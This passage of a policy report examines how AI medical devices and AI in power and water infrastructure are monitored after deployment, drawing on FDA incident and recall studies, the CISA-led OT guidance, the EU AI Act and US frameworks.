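Babic and colleagues linked 823 AI devices to 943 US reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a machine for identifying microbes and a blood-glucose monitor, accounted for 63 percent of the reports. The researchers caution that this high share does not make the products worse, since their manufacturers may be more diligent about reporting. The researchers also state that fewer than five devices account for over 98 percent of reports, but that is hard to reconcile with their table, where the four largest product categories contain 82 percent.

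Many reports lacked basic facts, and those on AI devices had more gaps than those on devices in general:

| Missing information | Reports on AI devices | Reports on all devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether a health professional reported it | 73% | 43% |
| When it happened | 32% | 22% |
| The reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

An investigator who doesn't know where an event happened cannot tell whether a model is failing at one hospital or everywhere.

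The categories are also a poor fit for AI. The FDA classifies each event as a death, an injury or a malfunction, and 91 percent of these reports were classified as malfunctions. Two were classified as deaths, but the callers did not attribute either death to the device. A model that misses more tumours in one group of patients than in another may never produce an event that a doctor would recognise as a malfunction. Incident reports are therefore better at revealing sudden, visible faults than gradual ones.

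### What recalls reveal about AI devices

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 FDA-cleared AI devices. Companies had recalled 60 of them (6.3 percent) in 182 recall events, 109 of which involved diagnostic or measurement errors.

About 43 percent of the recall events for AI devices came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for all devices cleared through the same route. Only about 3 percent of the AI devices had a recall within a year. Reuters described the 43 percent figure as a recall rate, but it measures the timing of recalls and does not show that AI devices are twice as likely to be recalled. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, a study of devices cleared up to July 2023, put the overall recall rate at 5.8 percent,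 lower than for comparable devices without AI.

Early recalls suggest that some testing before launch was inadequate. Most AI devices reach the US market through 510(k) clearance, which requires a manufacturer to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale but does not require a prospective trial on patients. Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

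The study also found that the odds were 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies, and suggests that investors may press such companies to launch quickly. Another possible reason is that public companies sell more units of each device, which gives a fault more chances to appear. The study cannot separate these explanations.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a later study using a different set of records, examined 903 AI devices, of which companies had recalled 43. Devices with a reported clinical study had a recall rate of 2.6 percent, compared with 7.8 percent for those without one. Half the recalls came within about 15 months of authorisation.

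Ren and colleagues also combined the US adverse-event reports with safety notices from 18 European countries. Companies had recalled eight of the 16 devices that appeared in both sources, but 22 of the 43 recalled devices appeared in neither. The researchers matched records by product name, so they may have missed some matches, but the result suggests that many faults are found in other ways, such as through a manufacturer's own tests.

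A recall happens only after somebody finds a fault and acts on it, so a low recall rate could mean that devices are safe or that few people are checking them. None of these studies can show which explanation is right, and none covers the Epic sepsis model, which hospitals received as part of their patient-record software, without FDA clearance.

### Reports of injuries in sinus surgery

Reuters investigated AI in surgical devices in February 2026. Its article, republished by Tuoi Tre News as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), focuses on TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. TruDi had been on sale for about three years when its maker added machine learning in 2021. In those three years, the FDA received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Since the addition, it has received at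 least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, and at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025.

These reports do not prove that AI caused the injuries. FDA reports can be incomplete, and several may describe the same event. Two patients who had strokes have sued, but the companies deny the allegations, and Reuters could not verify them. TruDi's current owner says no credible evidence links the injuries to the system or its AI.

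The increase in reports also doesn't account for how often surgeons used TruDi. Eight reports in three years is about 2.7 a year, and 100 in roughly four years is 25 a year, about nine times as many. If surgeons were also using TruDi nine times as often, the number of reports per operation would be unchanged. Investigators would need the number of operations, the software version in each one, and whether the surgeon used the AI function. A manufacturer could collect all three automatically.

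Investigating reports of device failures can substantially change how many are attributed to the AI. There were at least 16 reports that the AI in Medtronic's heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed them and concluded that its device had missed only one event, and it attributed some of the others to problems with displaying data. Medtronic was assessing its own product, so its conclusion also calls for some caution, but a regulator with access to the recordings could check it.

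### Approving model updates in advance

Medical-device companies normally need a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect safety. Repeating that review for each update would be slow for a model that improves with regular retraining. A predetermined change control plan lets the company get specified updates approved in advance. Knobbe Martens' *How to measure performance for AI-enabled medical devices* notes that the FDA has issued guidance on such plans for AI.

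In the three parts of a plan, the company describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. For example, a company that sells a model for finding fractures in X-rays might have a plan that allows it to retrain the model on new images every three months, provided that each version catches at least 92 percent of the fractures in a test set and does no worse in children than the previous version. The company cannot use the plan to release a version that fails either requirement. If it wants the model to look for tumours as well, it has to apply again.

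This is stricter than letting a vendor update a model whenever it likes, and faster than a full review each time. But the company could still release a poor version by luck. If a model really catches 90 percent of fractures, it has about a one-in-five chance of reaching 92 percent on a test with 200 fractures. If the company tries five such versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 70 percent. Larger test sets, new test images for each release, and a record of every failed attempt would help.

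A power or water utility could write a similar plan into a vendor's contract, with the tests run on the utility's own data.

### The FDA asks how to measure performance in use

Change control plans cover changes to the model, but its performance can also fall when the patient population changes. An FDA draft quoted in HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices* recommends that manufacturers generally have a plan to monitor performance after launch.

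The FDA's *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real-World* (2025) then acknowledged that many AI devices are evaluated mainly through retrospective tests or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how the devices will behave in changing conditions. The agency asked which measures people use, where they get their data, how they combine automated monitoring with expert review, and what triggers a closer look. It particularly wanted methods already in use at scale. These questions suggest that the FDA did not yet have a standard method it was ready to require.

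In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Its ideas include repeating benchmark tests periodically, having clinicians review samples of a device's output, and monitoring for drift, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA also asks how a manufacturer should detect changes that another company makes to the underlying model. The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Neither the paper nor the 2025 request creates a duty to monitor.

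The most contentious idea is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. A good argument for this is that a model that accepts open-ended questions can receive far more kinds of input than anyone could test beforehand, so some of its faults will appear only in use. But patients bear the risk until someone detects those faults, and the adverse-event database is too incomplete to rely on for detection. The exchange would be reasonable only if the manufacturer had working monitoring from the first day and the FDA could quickly stop sales if that monitoring failed.

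In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) thinks the monitoring ideas may require new legal powers. She adds that the FDA has suggested such an exchange for other devices but has been reluctant to make it. Staffing is another obstacle. Reuters reports that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one FDA unit left or lost their jobs in early 2025, and that the centre now leading the discussion paper lost about a third of its roughly 30 staff. The US health department says it is still recruiting and applies the same rigorous standards to AI as to other products.

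### Which of these arrangements power and water operators have

Learning from systems in service depends on shared reporting, protection for those who report, a body that can compel action, and many similar units. The table gives a rough comparison for the United States.

| | Aviation | Medical devices | Power grid | Water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reporting | Routine flight data and incident reports | Incident reports with many gaps | Reports of major disturbances, plus voluntary analysis of smaller events | Mostly voluntary, with an emphasis on security threats |
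| Protection for those who report | Strong for honest mistakes | Partial, since a report is not an admission of fault | Partial | Little designed for software faults |
| Power to compel a fix | Airworthiness directives | The FDA can order a recall, though most are voluntary | Binding standards, which take years to write | Emergency orders to individual utilities |
| Similar units | Thousands of aircraft of one type | Often hundreds or thousands | A few main vendors, but different local settings | About 50,000 community systems with varied equipment |

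Grid companies have a system for learning from failures that is closer to aviation's than water companies do. NERC, which writes the grid's reliability standards, publishes lessons from equipment and software failures without naming the companies involved. It can also issue alerts that list essential actions and require companies to report what they have done. Unlike an airworthiness directive, an alert does not make those actions compulsory. NERC can do that through a new standard, but the one on alarm monitors came 13 years after the 2003 blackout. The comparison with airworthiness directives is a little unfair to NERC, since a general rule takes longer to write than an order to replace one piece of software.

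The greatest difficulty in the water sector is that it has many utilities, most of them small. The Environmental Protection Agency can order a utility to act if its water endangers health, but acting site by site would be a slow way to remove a faulty program from thousands of utilities. A confidential reporting system would be easier to set up, because it needs a trusted host more than new legal powers. Staff are more likely to use it if the host is separate from the regulator, as NASA is from the FAA.

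AI may make infrastructure more like an aircraft fleet in one respect, because utilities with very different pumps and pipes may buy the same leak-detection model. The vendor may be the only organisation that knows which utilities use it. Until a regulator can compel the vendor to warn them, each utility could ask for a contract that requires the vendor to report, within a few days, any serious fault found at another customer and to name the affected versions.

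## What rules and guidance now ask of infrastructure operators

Few power or water operators belong to a system like aviation's for learning from faults in service, so much depends on what each operator is required to do about its own AI. As of December 2026, governments mostly offer advice. The EU has binding rules for some AI in infrastructure, but the main duties do not apply until December 2027. The advice and the EU rules are about AI, though operators can also apply some of the advice to older automation.

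### The joint guidance on operational technology

The most detailed advice is in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which CISA and ASD's ACSC wrote with seven other agencies from the US, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain. It has four principles:

1. Understand AI, including its risks and the training that staff need.
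2. Consider whether AI suits the task, and what to demand from vendors.
3. Establish governance, with clear responsibilities and thorough testing.
4. Embed oversight and failsafe practices.

Under the second principle, operators should first ask whether an established technology would do the job. In the agencies' fictional example, a company considering AI to predict generator failures sets targets in advance: 25 percent less downtime, 15 percent lower maintenance costs and a 10 percent improvement in equipment effectiveness. If operators write down such targets before buying a system, reviewers can later check its performance against them.

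The agencies warn that a plant can cause drift, making its own model less accurate, when it changes a production process. They recommend that operators set safe operating bounds that would reveal drift, validate models regularly, and continuously refine them with new data. Refining models carries its own risk, because each new version may make new mistakes. The agencies also call for validation in a simulated environment before deployment, which would address much of this risk if operators did it for every new version.

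Monitoring starts with an inventory of AI components and of anything that relies on them. Operators should log inputs and outputs, set performance indicators, and hold regular review sessions with vendors, governance boards and the people who use the system. The guidance sets no interval for these sessions.

Its worked example of monitoring could also miss inaccurate predictions. The system predicts equipment downtime, and a statistical check looks for outliers in the predictions. If actual downtime rose to 40 hours a month while the system kept predicting about 20, the check would find no outliers. Staff would have to compare the predictions with actual downtime to find the fault.

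The agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop, because problems can escalate before anyone notices. If a system only makes recommendations, staff can put them through the plant's existing change management process. The agencies also say that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

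They also want a fallback for every process that uses AI, either conventional automation or manual control. Operators should decide in advance how poorly the AI must perform before they switch to the fallback, and their safety and incident procedures should explain how to bypass or replace the AI. FirstEnergy had no such fallback for its alarms.

Vendor contracts should require the vendor to:

- explain the AI features in its products and where the models run;
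- disclose any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action;
- follow a policy on how it may use the operator's data;
- let the operator switch AI features on and off under agreed conditions.

The agencies also suggest that operators ask whether the product can work without a constant internet connection. Their list does not include advance notice of model updates or a right to stay on a tested version, so a vendor could meet every term and still replace the model without warning.

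Nobody has to do any of this. According to the disclaimer, the document imposes no requirements, and all actions taken under it are voluntary.

### Which infrastructure systems the EU AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act puts the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The Act's preamble gives the examples of systems that monitor water pressure and systems that control fire alarms in cloud computing centres.

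The Act's preamble describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. On a narrow reading, a program that runs a waterworks' pumps would not qualify, because the waterworks cannot function without it. However, the Act's main definition also covers components whose failure endangers people or property, and a failure of the pump program might well do so. An ordinary demand forecast is less likely to qualify under either description.

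Narrow procedural tasks and certain uses reviewed by people are not high-risk, according to FinTech Global's *Brussels delays high-risk AI rules, not the rulebook itself*, so a tool that only sorts customers' outage reports into categories would probably be exempt.

### What operators and vendors must do under the Act

The Act calls an organisation that uses an AI system a deployer. In infrastructure this is normally the operator. Under Article 26, it must:

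- use the system according to the vendor's instructions;
- assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority;
- monitor the system on the basis of the instructions, and inform the vendor where relevant;
- suspend the system if it may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, and tell the vendor and the authorities;
- report any serious incident immediately, first to the vendor and then to the authorities;
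- keep the system's logs for at least six months.

The requirement for authority is valuable because staff at several organisations in earlier sections saw warnings but could not act on them or had no duty to.

The operator's monitoring depends heavily on the vendor's instructions, which must cover necessary maintenance and how often to do it. If the instructions are poor, the monitoring may be poor too, as with the manufacturer's maintenance plan at Fort Totten. Six months of logs may also be too little, since the utility with rare transformer faults would need nearly six years of results to detect a serious decline in its model's performance.

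Article 72 requires the vendor, which the Act calls the provider, to have a written plan for monitoring the system after sale, and to actively collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life. The vendor uses this data, some of which can come from operators, to judge whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, including accuracy. A vendor with 50 customers could therefore notice a rare fault long before any one of them did, if they sent it their results.

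Vendors must report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days, but within two days if the incident is a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. It is debatable whether a four-day blackout is irreversible, though it could still count as a serious incident if somebody died. Operators and vendors that breach their duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

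### The delay to December 2027

These duties were to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI safety components inside regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Cooley.

Cobalt, another law firm, says the delay happened because the technical standards, the conformity assessment system and the European Commission's guidelines were not ready. It would have been unfair to make vendors prove compliance with standards that did not exist. That is a weaker reason for delaying the operators' duties, because a water company can compare a model's alerts with the leaks its crews find without a European standard.

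The Act's exemption for older systems matters more for set-and-forget adoption. It generally covers a high-risk system already in use when the duties begin, unless the system's design later changes significantly. Drift does not change a system's design, so a private utility could install a safety system in November 2027, leave it alone for ten years while it becomes less accurate, and never come under Article 26. A substantial update would bring the utility under that article. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

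### Frameworks in the United States

In November 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published a voluntary framework for AI in critical infrastructure. It covers all 16 sectors and divides responsibilities among five groups, including operators and AI developers. According to HSToday's *Agentic AI Expands Critical Infrastructure Attack Surface Beyond Governance*, the framework addresses three kinds of risk: attacks using AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in how people design or implement AI. Set-and-forget adoption belongs to the third. DHS encouraged operators to monitor how their AI performs and to share the results with developers.

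The framework's standing is now uncertain. It grew out of work under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked after returning to office, as IBTimes UK's *Alisa Valdes-Rodriguez Warns Trump's AI Deregulation Could Weaken US Cybersecurity* recounts. The framework is voluntary, and revoking the order did not by itself withdraw it. SC Media's *The government must designate AI as critical infrastructure sooner rather than later*, a September 2026 commentary, still recommends following it. But the department is unlikely to object if an operator ignores it.

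NIST, the US standards institute, already asks organisations in its voluntary general AI framework to decide how often they will review their AI risks, monitor systems in use, and assign people to disengage a system that behaves in unintended ways. It is now working on a version for critical infrastructure, covering office IT, OT and industrial control systems. Sheh and Stanley (2026) set out the concept in April 2026 in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page, the new version will point operators to specific practices to consider, and the general framework is under revision. ANSI (2026), which coordinates US standards, lists some of the intended uses, including systems that "degrade gracefully" in bad conditions while alerting human supervisors.

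The infrastructure version could add most by suggesting what to measure, and how often, for particular uses. For example, it could recommend comparing demand forecasts with actual demand every day and testing fault detectors with recorded faults every month and after each update.

### Sector rules and the Carnegie proposals

Sector regulators have imposed few binding duties to re-check AI. New York's order requires utilities to disclose their AI and their policies for it, but not to test the systems. NERC's standards require a monitor that detects when an alarm processor has failed, whether or not the processor uses AI. US bank supervisors dropped the annual review of models from their guidance in April 2026.

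British health regulation may be moving toward requiring continuous monitoring of AI after sale. An independent commission on AI in healthcare received 761 responses to its call for evidence and found broad consensus that AI will increasingly need such monitoring, including for drift. The trade association techUK, which had argued for this, also notes support for a national system for reporting AI incidents. The regulator would still have to turn these findings into rules.

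Pendleton and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in December 2026, want governments and companies to act before AI becomes too embedded to change. They address their recommendations to businesses, non-governmental bodies, and all branches of US federal and state government. They mainly compare AI adoption with utilities' move to connect their systems to the internet in the 1990s, which has left utilities struggling with cyber threats ever since. They think the stakes are higher with AI, partly because it will gradually replace staff who could step in. They also expect fixes to become prohibitively expensive if operators wait.

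The slow replacement of Epic's original sepsis model supports this argument for acting early. But regulators who act early may not yet know which checks matter. NERC could write a precise rule about alarm processors because investigators had established how FirstEnergy's had failed. Early rules are therefore safest when they require something useful for almost any system, such as a named owner and a record of results.

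### How the instruments compare

The table gives the main review provisions. Only the EU's are binding.

| | Who reviews | How often | Against what | Who sees the result | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint OT guidance | Operator, with its vendor | "Regularly" | Indicators and safety limits the operator sets | The operator's staff and board, and its vendor | Switch to conventional automation or manual control |
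| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Operator | As the vendor's instructions require | The vendor's instructions | Vendor and authorities, if there is a risk or serious incident | Suspend the system if it presents a risk |
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Vendor | Throughout the system's life | The Act's requirements | Vendor, and authorities on request or after a serious incident | Correct, disable, withdraw or recall it |
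| DHS framework | Operator | No interval | Performance in use | AI developers, if the operator shares it | Left to the operator |
| NIST's general framework | People the operator assigns | The operator decides | Intended use and the risks identified | Left largely to the operator | Override or disengage the system |

None of these provisions sets a minimum frequency for reviews. This is partly sensible because a forecasting system and an emergency shutdown system need very different schedules. But an operator could review both only every five years without clearly breaking any of the provisions. A better rule would let operators choose the interval but require them to record their reasons, which an inspector could question.

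The rules are also weak on independent review. Under the EU Act, the vendor writes the instructions and then analyses its own product's performance. Banks have long had their models checked by people who did not build them, but nothing in the table clearly requires a water company to do the same.

Routine results also rarely reach anyone outside the operator. European authorities will hear about dangers and serious incidents, but not necessarily about a model whose accuracy has been falling for two years without an accident. In *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*, the trade association techUK recommends that the British government map where operators use AI and who is responsible for it. Regulators would need this map before they could ask for routine results.

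In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) describe four modes of oversight and propose assigning them to infrastructure sectors according to the task's complexity, its risk and the severity of the consequences if it fails. This would be more useful to operators than a single category of high-risk AI, although systems in the same sector can differ greatly.

### Would any of them have forced a check in 2003?

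FirstEnergy's alarm software is a good test case because it had failed before and had gone five years without a major update. It was conventional software, so suppose an AI tool with the same history had been doing the same job.

If FirstEnergy had followed the joint guidance, staff logging the tool's output could have noticed that it had stopped producing alarms, and the incident plan would have covered the loss of the tool. But the guidance is voluntary, as are the DHS and NIST frameworks, so FirstEnergy could have ignored all three.

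The EU Act might not have applied either. If FirstEnergy had installed the tool before the Act's duties began and had not significantly changed its design since, the tool would have been exempt as an older system. A newly installed tool would probably have counted as a safety component, because its failure could endanger people. FirstEnergy would then have had to monitor the tool and, if the company recognised the earlier failures as a danger, suspend its use and tell the vendor. These duties could well have forced a check months before the blackout. On the afternoon of the blackout, IT staff would have had to test the alarms after the restart only if the vendor's instructions required it.

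NERC's rule on alarm monitors addresses this fault better than any of the others, but it would not help if the AI kept running and ranked important alarms too low.

The joint guidance does not cover the Epic sepsis model because it runs in patient-record software rather than operational technology (OT). The EU's infrastructure category does not include hospitals, so the model would fall under the Act's high-risk rules only by another route, such as the one for medical devices.

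### A fallback that staff have practised

Several of these instruments rely on people taking over from a failing system. Mail & Guardian's *The Best AI System Is Not the One That Never Fails* (2026), an opinion article, distinguishes human override (the ability to switch the AI off) from operational fallback (the ability to carry on without it). If staff no longer practise the task and the organisation has removed its other sources of information, switching off the AI only takes away a tool they depend on. The article suggests that control rooms should sometimes run with part of their AI unavailable, to see which decisions slow down and which operations have to stop.

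RAND's *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers* (2026) goes further and proposes a reserve of people who could keep essential services going, with funded training places, written procedures, periodic recertification and drills. As a warning, RAND cites the start of the pandemic, when US states had to call back retired programmers because their unemployment systems ran on COBOL, a language few younger programmers had learned. RAND concedes that such a reserve is inefficient until needed, and argues that markets will not provide enough of it without government help.

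The joint guidance warns about lost skills and recommends training staff to check AI outputs against other sensors or their own senses. But neither the guidance nor the EU Act sets a schedule for drills in which staff work without the AI. Such drills would be one of the easier duties for an inspector to verify, because each has a date, a list of participants and a result.

### Cost, duplication and delay

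Small operators have the best case against new duties. Crichton and colleagues list differences in resources as the first finding of their workshop. US water utilities have overworked staff, small budgets and ageing OT, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and the Institute for Security and Technology began its *Fragile Foundations Sprint* in September 2026 because AI was making things harder for small and rural operators. If reviewing one leak-detection model takes five working days a year, it uses about 0.5 percent of staff time at a utility with five employees, but about 0.005 percent at one with 500.

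Rules should ask less of small operators but not exempt them, because their customers also depend on safe water. A five-person utility could keep a list of its alerts and what crews found when they dug, and leave security audits and software tests to the vendor or a shared regional team. If it cannot manage even the list, it probably should not rely on the model for anything important.

The Payne Institute's *Managing the AI Future* adds that governance principles depend on institutions continuing to enforce them, which institutions under stress often cannot do. Operators given a long list of duties could therefore produce good paperwork at launch but do very little review afterwards. This is a reason to require a few easy checks, such as automatically comparing forecasts with results.

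Companies also complain about duplicated rules. Respondents to the British health commission wanted it to address "existing duplication and fragmented oversight". techUK proposes evidence that vendors and buyers can reuse, and wants governments to add AI to existing incident reports instead of creating new ones. These proposals would save its members money, but they are sensible anyway because one record of a model's results could satisfy several regulators. Each operator would still have to do its own local validation.

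The last objection is that rules delay benefits. The SC Media commentary opposes regulation that slows deployment and argues that rigid checklists become obsolete almost immediately. In Business News This Week's *Alliance for Critical Infrastructure Adds Six Sector CEOs*, an industry alliance points out that both inaction and change carry risks. The alliance was discussing upgrades to protect against cyberattacks, and in the same statement it called for careful testing and staged rollouts.

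Testing a system before launch delays its benefits. If a leak detector would save a utility $10,000 a month, two months of local testing cost it $20,000. A duty to review the system every few months after launch does not delay those benefits, and the reviews can show whether the utility is really saving the $10,000. The rule can also avoid going out of date if it specifies what the operator must be able to show, such as its latest comparison of the system's output with actual results, and leaves the method open.

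Congress may take up some of these issues in 2027. MeriTalk's *As AI Cyber Threat Increases, Congress May Act* reports that a senior Democratic aide on the House's infrastructure security subcommittee said recent outages had put members under pressure to respond. The transportation secretary attributed one of those outages, a nationwide halt to flights, to an incorrectly configured router. The discussion was mainly about cyberattacks and hiring more security staff, which would do little about an unchecked model that has not been attacked.
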